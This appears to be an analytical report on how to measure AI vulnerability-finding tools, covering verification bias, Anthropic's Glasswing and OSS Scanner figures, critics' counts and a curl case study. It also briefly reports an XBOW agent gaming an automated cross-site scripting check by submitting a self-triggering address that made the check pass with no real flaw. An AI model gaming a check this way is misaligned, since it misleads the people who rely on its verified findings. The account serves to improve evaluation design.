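How hard a flaw is to find depends on the tool as well as the flaw, but the depletion model treats difficulty as a property of the flaw alone. A fuzzer may run for years without producing the sequence of messages that triggers a flaw, while a tool that reads the protocol's specification might notice that the code violates it. A program that has been thoroughly searched with one method can therefore still contain most of the flaws that another method could find.

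Earlier searches of the same code can produce very different results for tools that perform equally well on new code. Suppose a second tool finds 50% of the easy flaws in the model, 70% of the medium ones and 65% of the hard ones. On the original target it would find 57.5 flaws, as many as the first tool. After three scans with the first tool, about 19 flaws remain, nearly all medium or hard. A fourth scan with the first tool would find 3.9 of them, but a scan with the second tool would find 13. If each scan also produced 30 false findings, precision would be 12% for the first tool and 30% for the second.

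The wolfSSL case suggests that such differences are real, because Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities that the company's many earlier searches had missed. But we can't tell from this how much of the gain came from a different approach and how much from greater skill or a bigger search. Several AI tools scanned curl in turn, so those scans allow a closer look.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analyzed thousands of security reports for Firefox and for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. It found significant differences between the types of vulnerabilities that internal teams, outside bug hunters and attackers discovered. One group's failure to find vulnerabilities is therefore limited evidence that another group would find none.

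Maturity also changes whenever developers add code. Suppose that between the second and third scans of the model target, new features introduce 20 flaws with the original mix of difficulty. The third scan would then find 18.3 flaws instead of 6.8, more than the second scan did, and precision would rise to 38%. A reader who didn't know about the new code might think the tool had improved.

Ozment and Schechter counted 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, 53 of which came from code that developers had added or changed after the 1998 release. The new or altered code in the next version had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 8.6 for the original code. That version introduced programs that handle encryption and keys, which may have attracted more attention from people looking for flaws.

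### Evidence from lifetimes and rediscovery

If searching steadily depletes the flaws in old code, known flaws there should become rarer over time. Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 in Firefox from 2011 to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* The number of known vulnerabilities per million lines fell in both programs. In newly added code, it rose and fell without a clear trend, which supports the point that new code keeps adding material that earlier searches have not covered.

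Some of the decline may be an illusion, because Shi and colleagues could count only vulnerabilities discovered by 2020, and people had had less time to examine the latest versions. But the finding agrees with the drop in reports of old OpenBSD flaws. That comparison doesn't have the same problem because all those flaws were present from the start.

Many flaws last a long time even though people keep searching for them. Shi and colleagues estimate that half of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities survived for more than 477 days after release, and a tenth for more than seven years. For Firefox, the figures are 308 days and about four years. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured lifetimes in 11 open-source projects. According to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*, the average was four years, with about two years for Chromium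 and seven for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

Long lifetimes fit the depletion model, in which hard flaws survive many scans. They also fit the objection that earlier methods were unsuited to finding those flaws, and they would result if nobody had looked at the code. A project's age is therefore a poor substitute for a record of who searched it and how. The true average lifetimes are probably longer than the measured ones, which leave out flaws that nobody has found yet.

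Better methods should shorten flaws' lifetimes, and OpenBSD provides slight evidence of this. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of an area of memory, had a median lifetime of 1,073 days if introduced before 2011 and 603 days if introduced later. But a flaw introduced in 2015 could have lasted at most five years by the end of the study, so newer flaws would appear shorter-lived even if the methods had not improved.

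Rediscovery is a more direct test of whether different searchers find the same flaws. Atefi and colleagues found that a second person independently reported 8.6% of the vulnerabilities in Chromium's stable releases, the versions for ordinary users, and 9.3% of those in Firefox's.

The capture–recapture formula, which would turn such a small overlap into a huge estimate of undiscovered flaws, doesn't apply here because developers were fixing the flaws all along. Vulnerabilities in stable releases stayed open for 81 days on average in Chromium and 74 in Firefox, which limited the time for anyone to find them again.

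The time allowed for rediscovery also matters when comparing stable releases with development releases, which are newer and less tested. In Chromium, people rediscovered only 4.3% of the vulnerabilities that affected development releases alone, but developers fixed those in 12 days on average. Dividing each rediscovery rate by the average time to a fix gives a rough daily rate, which was about three times as high for the development releases. Only 198 outsiders had reported flaws in the development releases, compared with 1,297 for the stable releases. Both facts suggest that flaws in the less tested code were easier to find.

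Firefox shows less of a difference between development and stable releases. People rediscovered 12.4% of the vulnerabilities in its development releases, but these stayed open for 103 days, and the daily rate of rediscovery was about the same as for stable releases. Fewer outsiders had reported flaws in the development releases (285, compared with 413), so those flaws may still have been somewhat easier to find. But the number of reporters is a crude measure of effort, and it leaves out internal teams.

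Together, these studies support the idea that earlier searches leave fewer vulnerabilities to find when the code and the search methods stay much the same. They give little reason to expect vulnerabilities to stay scarce when either one changes. Decades of expert audits should therefore lower expectations for another search of the same kind, but they are much weaker evidence about what a new kind of search, or a search of code added last month, would find.

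## Checking who decided that a finding was real

Precision, sensitivity and estimates of how many flaws remain all depend on someone sorting findings into real and false. Medical researchers call the procedure for doing this the reference standard. Lunet and colleagues could score their pathologists only because a DNA test showed which patients had the infection. Software has no equivalent test, so anyone who publishes results has to choose among several imperfect standards.

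### What each standard proves

| Reference standard | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | The model gives the same verdict when asked again | Whether either verdict is right |
| A reproduced crash | The program misbehaves on a particular input | Whether an attacker could supply that input, and whether the crash matters for security |
| An outside security firm | A skilled person reproduced the problem and thinks it real | Whether the maintainers agree, and whether they already knew |
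| The maintainer's verdict | The people who set the project's security rules think the bug breaks one | Whether they judged correctly |
| A shipped patch | The maintainers thought the code worth changing | Whether the bug was a vulnerability, and who found it first |
| A CVE record | An authorized organization recognized a vulnerability | How many real vulnerabilities never got a record |

The model's own confidence is the weakest standard. Dolan-Gavitt reported in a 2025 conference talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, that simply asking a language model whether a vulnerability was real gave a very high rate of false positives. Models have improved since, but a second copy of the same model still tends to repeat the first one's mistakes.

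A crash proves a bug exists, but not that an attacker can reach it. A tester can make almost any internal function crash by calling it directly with values the rest of the program would never pass.

Maintainers are the best judges of whether a bug breaks their project's security rules, because they decide what those rules are. They can still make mistakes, such as dismissing a report too quickly when they are overworked. A rejection means the tool was wrong about the code only if the bug doesn't exist. Maintainers may also reject a report because the bug has no security impact or because someone reported it earlier.

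A patch is strong evidence that a finding is real, because maintainers seldom rewrite code in response to a false report, but it comes late. Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity bug at two weeks. At that point, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs Anthropic had reported. The true average is probably longer, because the two-week figure leaves out bugs that were still unpatched. Anthropic also expected to miss some patches, because maintainers don't always publish an advisory and it relied on Claude to look for the unannounced ones.

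A patch also doesn't show that the tool deserves credit for the finding. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those flaws were probably real, but somebody else may have found them first.

The number of CVE records depends on who counts them. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic listed 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories for its open-source program. A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributed 442 CVE records to Anthropic, based on a search that also covered Linux code changes and included a manual check of advisories.

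### Anthropic's definition of a valid finding

Outside firms judged 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed (94.2%) to be valid. Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if someone had already reported the bug, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it lies outside the project's threat model (the attackers and inputs the project means to defend against) or in code that attackers can't normally reach.

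Anthropic uses this definition because the firms deliver their verdicts before the maintainers see a report, and only the maintainers can say whether they intend to fix a bug. Anthropic adds that a firm may sometimes misclassify a finding, and calls the count of valid findings just one proxy for impact.

That is a fair way to measure whether Claude read the code correctly, since a known bug is still a bug. But a real bug isn't always a vulnerability, so the 94.2% is closer to a precision for bugs than for vulnerabilities. It also doesn't measure how many of the bugs were new.

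A smaller set of results shows how much the definition of a valid finding can change the measured accuracy. In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers (people who attack systems with the owner's permission) checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. That makes 99% of the findings valid if duplicates count and 88% if they don't.

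The figure falls further when reviewers must also agree on severity. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 of these valid (90.6%) but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094 (62.4%). The second percentage is the better measure of how often Mythos Preview is right about a serious vulnerability. Nearly all of these reviewers worked for six firms that Anthropic had engaged, but a firm with a motive to please its client would be unlikely to have downgraded or rejected more than a third of the findings.

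Anthropic's largest total depends partly on its partners' own verdicts. In the May update, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners searched their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. The partners know their own code and security rules, so their verdicts may be better informed than an outside firm's. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the program, because companies can patch their own products without announcing it.

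### The findings that nobody has reviewed

The 94.2% rate covers only 17% of the 37,966 candidates. Reviewers didn't choose those findings at random, because Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity ones, so the rate may not apply to the other 31,590. The error that can result from checking only a non-random subset of findings is called verification bias.

If every unreviewed candidate were false, 6,009 of the 37,966 candidates would be real, or 16%. If all the unreviewed ones were real, the share would be 99%, and if half were, it would be 57%. The counts alone don't rule out any of these figures, although the extremes are unlikely.

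The bias could run either way. Severe findings might be valid more often than mild ones if the model rates a flaw as severe only when it has a working demonstration, or less often if it tends to overrate severity. The OSS Scanner results suggest that severe findings are valid more often. The penetration testers rejected one of 97 findings rated high or critical, while curl's maintainers, who received 45 findings rated low or medium, rejected 19 of the first 25 they judged. But the maintainers also applied a stricter standard, and curl had already been heavily searched.

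Anthropic's figures for May point slightly the other way. By then, firms had reviewed 1,900 findings of all severities and judged 1,726 valid. Subtracting the findings that Claude rated high or critical gives a rough split:

| Claude's rating | Candidates | Reviewed | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical | 6,202 | 1,752 | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Medium or low | 16,817 | 148 | 139 (94%) |

The split is approximate because Anthropic's own staff assessed a few of the 1,752, while the total of 1,900 covers only the firms.

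These numbers allow the standard correction for verification bias, which works when the evaluator knows how the reviewers chose what to check. The evaluator divides the candidates into groups by whatever guided the choice, here Claude's severity rating, and works out the share of valid findings in each group. Each group then counts in proportion to its size among all candidates instead of its size among the reviewed ones:

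corrected rate = (6,202 × 90.6% + 16,817 × 94%) ÷ 23,019 ≈ 93%

The correction barely changes the uncorrected May rate of 90.8%. But it gives nearly three-quarters of the weight to medium and low findings, and reviewers had looked at fewer than 1% of those. It also assumes that reviewers chose at random within each group. If they picked medium and low findings that came with a working demonstration, or those in the most important projects, the corrected rate could be far too high. Fixing that would require a record of how they chose. If they had reviewed no medium or low findings, the correction would be impossible because those groups would have no rate to weight.

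Anthropic made a similar assumption when it projected that the candidates Mythos Preview had already produced would include almost 3,900 open-source flaws of high or critical severity, which is 62.4% of 6,202. The reviewers had confirmed 1,094.

Reviewing a random sample would remove most of this uncertainty with modest extra work. Suppose Anthropic picked 400 of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates at random and the firms judged 240 of them, or 60%, to be valid. The margin of error would be about five percentage points. Adding the findings already reviewed would put the valid share of all candidates at about 66%, with a range of 62% to 70% instead of 16% to 99%. Reviewing 400 findings would take about one-sixteenth of the work the firms have already done. They would have to give a verdict on every finding in the sample, including the tedious ones, because dropping the hard cases would bring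 the bias back.

### VulnCheck's criticisms

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, is the most persistent outside critic of these figures. He relies mainly on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Most entries show little more than a date, a status, severity ratings and a code that will later prove what the finding was.

A 91.4% rate of valid findings is compatible with the ledger's counts in September 2026, when Garrity found 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones and questioned the rate. An entry can be withdrawn because the finding was false, because it duplicated a known issue, or because Anthropic edited the details and the edited version received a new entry. The number of fixes was low partly because maintainers had not had time to make them, as fixing a flaw can take months while withdrawing an entry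 takes a moment. Comparing the two counts therefore reveals little about precision.

Garrity also compared severity ratings for the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that highly, so the maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings. In May, the outside firms had agreed with 69% of Claude's high or critical ratings, excluding findings they judged invalid. Both results suggest that Claude overstates severity, and the maintainers' ratings suggest that the firms may do so too.

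In May, Claude rated 27% of all candidates as serious. The 91.5% here is higher because findings with high ratings went to reviewers first and so reached maintainers first. This selection also favors findings that Claude overrated, which makes the gap look larger than it would in a random sample. The comparison covers few cases, because a maintainer's rating usually becomes available only with a published advisory. The causes of the gap are also hard to trace. Garrity complains in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic doesn't publish the component scores a reader would need to work out why two ratings differ.

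VulnCheck's November update reported 217 fixed findings, only 15 more than in September, although the number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000. The count is accurate for the ledger's "fixed" label, but KIberblick notes that Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patched findings on the same date. Garrity had recorded 421 on the dashboard in September, so by that measure maintainers patched 208 more findings in two months.

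The update also reported a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. In the ledger, however, "duplicate" means that a finding turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The update gives the number as 1,654 in one place and 1,670 in another, and only the first fits the ledger's total of 7,349 entries:

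217 fixed + 4,866 reported + 193 not yet reported + 1,654 duplicates + 419 withdrawn = 7,349

The duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger, so any count of findings may be well above the number of distinct flaws. The rate of valid findings doesn't show this, because two correct reports of one bug count as two successes.

VulnCheck also found it suspicious that the rate had risen from 90.8% in May to 94.2%. The rise implies that the firms judged about 96% of the findings they reviewed in between to be valid. Newer models, easier targets or a change in which findings went to review could explain that. VulnCheck also suspects that the rate is never updated to reflect later verdicts. That suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic's dashboard shows how many reports maintainers have answered, but not how many of the findings confirmed by the firms maintainers later rejected. That number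 would be the best available test of the firms' judgment.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its September review with a sales pitch, so it has some interest in showing that others' figures are unreliable. KIberblick, which defends part of Anthropic's record, runs its own small AI vulnerability search. Neither interest changes the counts, which anyone can check against the ledger. Loose wording can still spread quickly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) described the 5,276 entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals as validated, although Anthropic had sent thousands of them to maintainers without outside review.

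### Checks that run the code

Some developers do without a human judge by making the AI system prove its findings. XBOW, a company that builds AI agents to attack web applications, requires the agent to supply evidence that non-AI software then checks, according to Dolan-Gavitt's talk.

In one method, XBOW plants a secret string where an attacker should not be able to reach it, such as in a protected file or a database. The string is too long to guess, so an agent that returns it must have broken in. Other checks need no access to the target. If an agent claims it can insert commands into a website's database queries, XBOW asks it for two requests that tell the database to pause, one for one second and the other for five. XBOW then sends both and measures the difference in response time.

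These checks can pass when there is no flaw if they are badly designed. One of XBOW's checks required an agent to prove cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, by providing a web address that made a message box appear. XBOW forgot to restrict the type of address, so the agent submitted one that consisted of a command to show the box, and the check passed without any flaw in the target.

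Stricter checks let fewer false findings through but reject more real ones. To prove that an attacker can read any file on a server, an agent could supply a request that returns the server's list of user accounts. This evidence is easy to produce but also easy to fake. XBOW could instead require a program that fetches any file the checker names, but an agent that has found a real flaw may fail to write one.

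XBOW used such checks in a search of publicly available web applications and reported 174 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had CVE records by the time of the talk. About 650 more issues had yet to be reported. Almost half of the reported vulnerabilities were one type of cross-site scripting, for which XBOW had an automatic check. The mix of findings may therefore reflect what the checks could confirm as well as what the applications contained.

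Execution is a poor test for flaws that depend on what the software is supposed to allow. A program can show that one user opened another user's invoice, but not whether the two are colleagues who share an account. Dolan-Gavitt lists access to other users' records and errors in business logic (the rules for things like payments and refunds) as hard to validate automatically. Planting a secret by hand in a private area helps with some of these flaws, and XBOW used this method to find a way around the access controls in the project-management program Redmine. Even retrieving a secret doesn't always prove there is a flaw, because some home storage devices deliberately let their users read every file.

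Flaws of this kind are common. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, drew a random sample of 50 recent vulnerabilities and classed 40 as semantic errors, such as letting a customer cancel someone else's payment. A tool that counts only crashes could have excellent precision and still miss most of the vulnerabilities in such a sample.

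### Labels that depend on the surrounding code

Benchmarks also need a reference standard, and most take it from patches. Researchers find a code change that fixed a vulnerability and label the functions it modified as vulnerable. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) tested this labelling on three widely used datasets. Two of the three researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled as vulnerable.

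Only 39% to 65% of the functions, depending on the dataset, had caused a vulnerability. Many of the others had changed only as a side effect of the repair. For instance, if developers fix an overflow by giving a function an extra argument for the size of a memory area, they must also edit every function that calls it. So even when a patch is good evidence that a project had a flaw, it may not reliably show where the flaw was. The researchers' judgments were fallible too, since the two of them agreed on 82% of the functions before discussing their differences.

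Their second result is that they could not tell from the text of any of the 151 functions that had caused a vulnerability, taken alone, that it was vulnerable. One of them divides by a number that it receives from elsewhere in the program and crashes if the number is zero, but it is harmless if every caller checks for zero first. The researchers also tried to invent surrounding code that would make each of 90 functions labeled secure vulnerable, and succeeded with 82.

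A detector could estimate the chance that an isolated function is vulnerable from how such functions usually turn out, just as doctors estimate the chance of a disease from incomplete information. Risse and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether an isolated function is vulnerable. Cichoń and Dmitruk's classifier usually ranked the vulnerable version of a function above the fixed one, which shows that the text carries information. But the classifier only had to compare two versions, one of which was known to be flawed. Deciding whether a missing check matters in a particular program is a different task, and there any verdict based on the function alone can turn out to be wrong once the callers' code is considered.

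High benchmark scores don't refute the argument either. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appeared in a function, with no information about word order. On one dataset it reached an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best published system.

Liu and Böhme propose asking a tool for an explanation instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Their tool states what is wrong with a function and under what conditions an attacker could exploit it, and a finding counts as correct if it matches the CVE description and the patch. The tool explained 39 of the 50 known vulnerabilities and produced 7.9 findings for each vulnerability it explained. If all the unmatched findings were false, about one in eight findings would be correct. The true precision is probably higher, because Liu and Böhme judged many of the unmatched findings reasonable but had no reference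 standard for them.

Maintainers can also supply the context before the search begins. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scanning open-source projects with the model Mythos 5 and basing each scan on the project's own threat model, which let maintainers exclude findings that fell outside it. Such a scan should have higher precision by the maintainers' standard than one without a threat model, even if Mythos 5 reads the code equally well in both.

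## curl: one heavily searched target, 2019 to 2026

The curl project tries to publish every vulnerability report it receives, including those it rejects, along with its verdict. Since October 2026, outsiders can also comment on less serious claims before the team decides, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. These records let readers follow many searches of one program, with largely the same people judging the results.

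### How well people had searched curl

curl had 176,000 lines of C code in May 2026, and Stenberg calculated that developers had written or rewritten the average line about four times. The program runs in an estimated thirty billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions, so researchers and attackers alike have good reason to examine it.

curl's developers also search the code for vulnerabilities themselves. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) lists their precautions, which include nonstop fuzzing, static analysis, tools that detect memory errors during tests, a ban on certain risky functions, and AI reviewers for proposed changes.

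Outside audits of curl found less over time. In 2016, five experts from the security company Cure53 spent 20 days on curl and found nine security flaws, four of them high severity, according to Security Affairs' *curl flaws*. In 2022, several hundred hours of expert work led to only two CVE records, according to *The 2022 curl security audit* (Stenberg, 2022). The depletion model predicts such a drop when similar searches follow one another. By May 2026, the project had published 188 CVE records, about 170 of them before 2026.

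### The confirmed share of reports

curl paid a bug bounty from 2019 until the end of January 2026, with rewards from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Six years into the program, Stenberg, who posts on social media as bagder, counted 520 reports. Of these, 78 (15%) were vulnerabilities and 104 (20%) were plain bugs. Stenberg had marked only 11 as "AI slop", his term for worthless reports written by AI.

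The confirmed share then fell. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg estimated that one report in six used to be real, compared with one in 20 or 30 by early 2026. A report from May 2025 described a flaw in a function that doesn't exist in curl and included made-up debugger output.

But AI tools were already producing good reports. In December 2025, the project had three vulnerabilities waiting for publication, all found by AI-powered tools, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. Two of the six reports that arrived that week were still clearly slop.

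Stenberg believed people were sending invented reports in the hope of a reward, so the project ended the bounty. It also moved its vulnerability reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on March 1. From then on, the reports were much better. By April the confirmed share was back to 15% or 16% and slop was no longer a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026).

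When someone asked why the quality of reports had changed in March, bagder (2026) replied that curl had changed nothing and the tools had changed. That answer leaves out the bounty, which had ended only a month earlier. Before the better reports began to arrive, Stenberg noted that reports had dropped substantially, which suggests that the bounty had attracted some of the bad ones. The move to GitHub may also have discouraged people from reporting.

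Better tools are still the more likely cause of the rise in quality. More than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and wolfSSL, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend, and the end of curl's bounty can't explain the trend in those projects.

The confirmed share also doesn't show the large increase in the number of reports. In May 2026, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). If about 15% were vulnerabilities in both years, people were finding four to five times as many vulnerabilities as in 2024.

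### The AI scans in order

The first large AI scans of curl used tools from two companies, ZeroPath and AISLE. By October 2025, the developers had worked through 809 potential issues from these tools, and about 15% had led to fixes. In *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025), Stenberg said he thought most of the easy fixes were done and returns were diminishing. By May 2026, these two tools and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVE records.

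The table shows four later searches. The 95% interval is the range of acceptance rates reasonably compatible with each result, assuming the findings are independent.

| Search in 2026 | Findings | Accepted as vulnerabilities | 95% interval | Real problems of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 (20%) | 4% to 62% | 2 |
| Trail of Bits, June | 22 | 1 (5%) | 1% to 22% | Most |
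| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 (21%) | 10% to 38% | 28 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 (11%) | 5% to 24% | 41 |

These results don't show which tools are more precise, because all four are consistent with a single acceptance rate of 15%, the average for the bounty's first six years.

The findings also differ in kind. The five from Mythos Preview are the ones it labeled as confirmed vulnerabilities. curl's team rejected three because they described documented behavior, and classed a fourth as a plain bug. The full report contained 35 findings, according to *[Daniel's week] July 3, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). The model had described many of the others as ordinary bugs, and Stenberg counted about twenty bugs, with hardly any false positives.

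An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the June search, in cooperation with OpenAI and presumably using its models. The 22 issues it found varied in severity and included unclear documentation and a few false positives, according to *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026).

The August search comes closest to a controlled comparison. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then ran its system and sent the curl team 29 reports. The team accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and AISLE says that only one of the others was a false positive. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) presents this as a six-to-zero win over the leading AI companies' systems.

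The tools searched nearly the same code, and the curl team judged the results. But the score of zero excludes anything Mythos and Codex Security had found earlier, because the maintainers had already dealt with it. AISLE had also searched curl before, although it had improved its system since. Nobody has published how much each search cost or how long it ran, so AISLE may have put more money or time into its search. The result is still good evidence that code can have flaws left to find after one tool reports none.

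### Why 11% and 91% are both right

Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent its findings to curl on November 5, 2026, soon after the project had signed up for the service. The email announced 45 security vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's first verdicts:

- 5 vulnerabilities, all low severity
- 36 plain bugs
- 3 findings that weren't bugs
- 1 finding that had the problem backwards, so that the proposed patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about

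By curl's standard, 11% of the findings were vulnerabilities, but 91% pointed to a real problem in the code. The 95% interval for the second figure, 79% to 97%, includes the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, where real bugs count as valid even if they fall outside a project's threat model.

Much of the gap between 11% and 94% may therefore come from different definitions of a real finding. The comparison is rough because the outside firms behind the dashboard's figure prioritized findings that Claude rated high or critical, and those came from many other projects. But it provides no evidence that the scanner analyzed curl's code less accurately.

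The longer record shows the same split between finding defects and recognizing vulnerabilities:

| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Plain bugs | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty's first six years | 15% | 20% | 35% |
| 2026, before the OSS Scanner batch | about 15% | about 43% | about 58% |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 91% |

The middle row is approximate because it combines a confirmed share from April with a plain-bug share that Stenberg gave in November. Even so, the share of reports that identify a real defect has risen a great deal, while the share that identify a vulnerability has not.

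Stenberg likewise concludes that the scanner's reports were high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Giving the scanner curl's disclosure policy in advance, much as the Apache foundation uses each project's threat model, might remove many of the 36 plain bugs from the list of claimed vulnerabilities, but it would do little to improve the 91%.

### Causes that changed together

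Between 2025 and late 2026, the tools changed, the reward ended, maintainers fixed hundreds of bugs, and the curl team raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Any of these could change the share of reports that are confirmed.

The higher standard matters most for the November result. On October 26, ten days before the scanner's findings arrived, the project was under heavy pressure from the number of reports and began to handle low- and medium-severity claims in public. Stenberg also announced that he would reject more claims that posed no real danger to users. He wrote that many recent reports depended on strange combinations of options that no application was likely to use.

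Earlier in 2026, about one in four of the real problems that people reported to curl counted as a vulnerability. At that rate, the scanner's 41 real problems would have included about 11 vulnerabilities instead of five, and the acceptance rate would have been about 24% instead of 11%. The stricter standard could explain the difference, but the scanner may also have reported trivial problems that a person would have left out, or the remaining flaws may have been milder.

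The team's decisions on borderline reports were never entirely predictable. In April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then reclassified it as a plain bug, as he recounts in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). One changed decision would move the acceptance rate for the Mythos scan from 20% to 0% or 40%, but would move the rate for the OSS Scanner batch by only about two percentage points.

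curl can't reject whatever it likes, however. Anyone who disagrees can appeal within the CVE Program, which may assign an identifier against the project's wishes. In February 2026, a reporter appealed over a bug in how curl checked certificates for host names that began with a dot. Such names are illegal in the internet's naming system, so an attack would have required a very unusual setup. MITRE, the organization that decided the appeal, sided with curl in June. The case is one piece of outside evidence that curl's standard was reasonable before the change in October.

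The evidence that the tools improved is stronger, because some of the other changes should have made their results look worse. About 15% of the 809 potential issues in the first scans led to a fix, while 91% of the OSS Scanner's findings were real problems. Between those scans, the developers removed hundreds of bugs, which should have made correct findings rarer. The stricter standard for vulnerabilities doesn't affect this comparison, because both figures include bugs that aren't vulnerabilities. Part of the increase may come from stricter filtering, since the first lists contained anything that looked suspicious.

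Someone could measure the effect of the new standard directly, because many of the reports are public. Maintainers could take a random sample of reports from before and after October 2026, remove the dates and original verdicts, and judge them all again by one standard. If the acceptance rates were equal, the new standard would explain the difference in the original rates.

### The vulnerabilities that were left

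By mid-November 2026, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly half as many as it had published in all previous years combined. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July, to give the maintainers a rest.

The increase was under way before the Mythos scan. In April, reports were arriving at a record rate, and Stenberg thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. People kept finding flaws after the scan in May, which had made curl look almost free of them. On June 24, the project released a version that fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities (Paganini, 2026, *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*). AISLE (2026) found six of them and credits Stenberg's post about Mythos with prompting a wave of research. The post can't explain the earlier rise, but the count probably partly reflects how many people were looking, as it may have in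 the OpenBSD data.

New code probably accounts for only a minority of the vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports that curl vulnerabilities are more than eight years old on average when found, with a median age of more than six years. Those figures cover curl's whole history, but they suggest that many of the flaws confirmed in 2026 had gone undetected through years of fuzzing and several audits.

The types of flaws help explain how they survived. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81, so most of the others were not the memory errors that fuzzers are best at catching. Several of the flaws that AISLE found in June involved curl using the wrong password, reusing a connection it should have closed, or accepting the wrong type of server key, all of which a program can do without crashing.

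AISLE's later audit supports the idea that a target's maturity depends on the method used to search it. It was the fifth outside audit of curl and produced 18 of the 24 CVE records in the October release, compared with two from the whole 2022 audit. AISLE says its tools and staff found 35 vulnerabilities and 160 other bugs in curl in 12 months. Stenberg confirms the vulnerability count and says no other group or individual has found as many.

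Nearly all the vulnerabilities from 2026 were of low or medium severity. On September 15, however, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a high-severity flaw that she had found with OSS Scanner, before curl joined the service. It was the first flaw curl had rated high since October 2023, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

The flaw affects uploads over HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers over one connection. If a malicious server interrupts an upload in a particular way, curl keeps a reference to memory it has already released. Data from the server can then end up in that memory and let the server run its own code on the user's machine. A crash is more likely than a successful attack, which Stenberg considers unlikely because the upload has to be about the right size and the memory has to be arranged in a certain way.

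This one finding mattered more than the 45 the same service sent in November, all of which proved to be low severity or less. Ranking by number of findings would put the November batch first.

### Stenberg's verdict on Mythos

After the May scan, Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was primarily marketing. He saw no evidence that it found more issues, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. But in the same post, he described AI tools in general as significantly better than any traditional code analyzer.

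The earlier tools had led to at least 200 fixes, and Mythos had found about twenty bugs. Stenberg also notes in the post that the first tools had many more and easier bugs to find, which is a good reason not to compare the counts. Those tools also ran over many months, while the Mythos figure comes from a single scan. In the depletion model, the third of three identical scans found only about an eighth as many flaws as the first. Mythos could therefore be as good as its predecessors, or better, despite the tenfold drop in findings.

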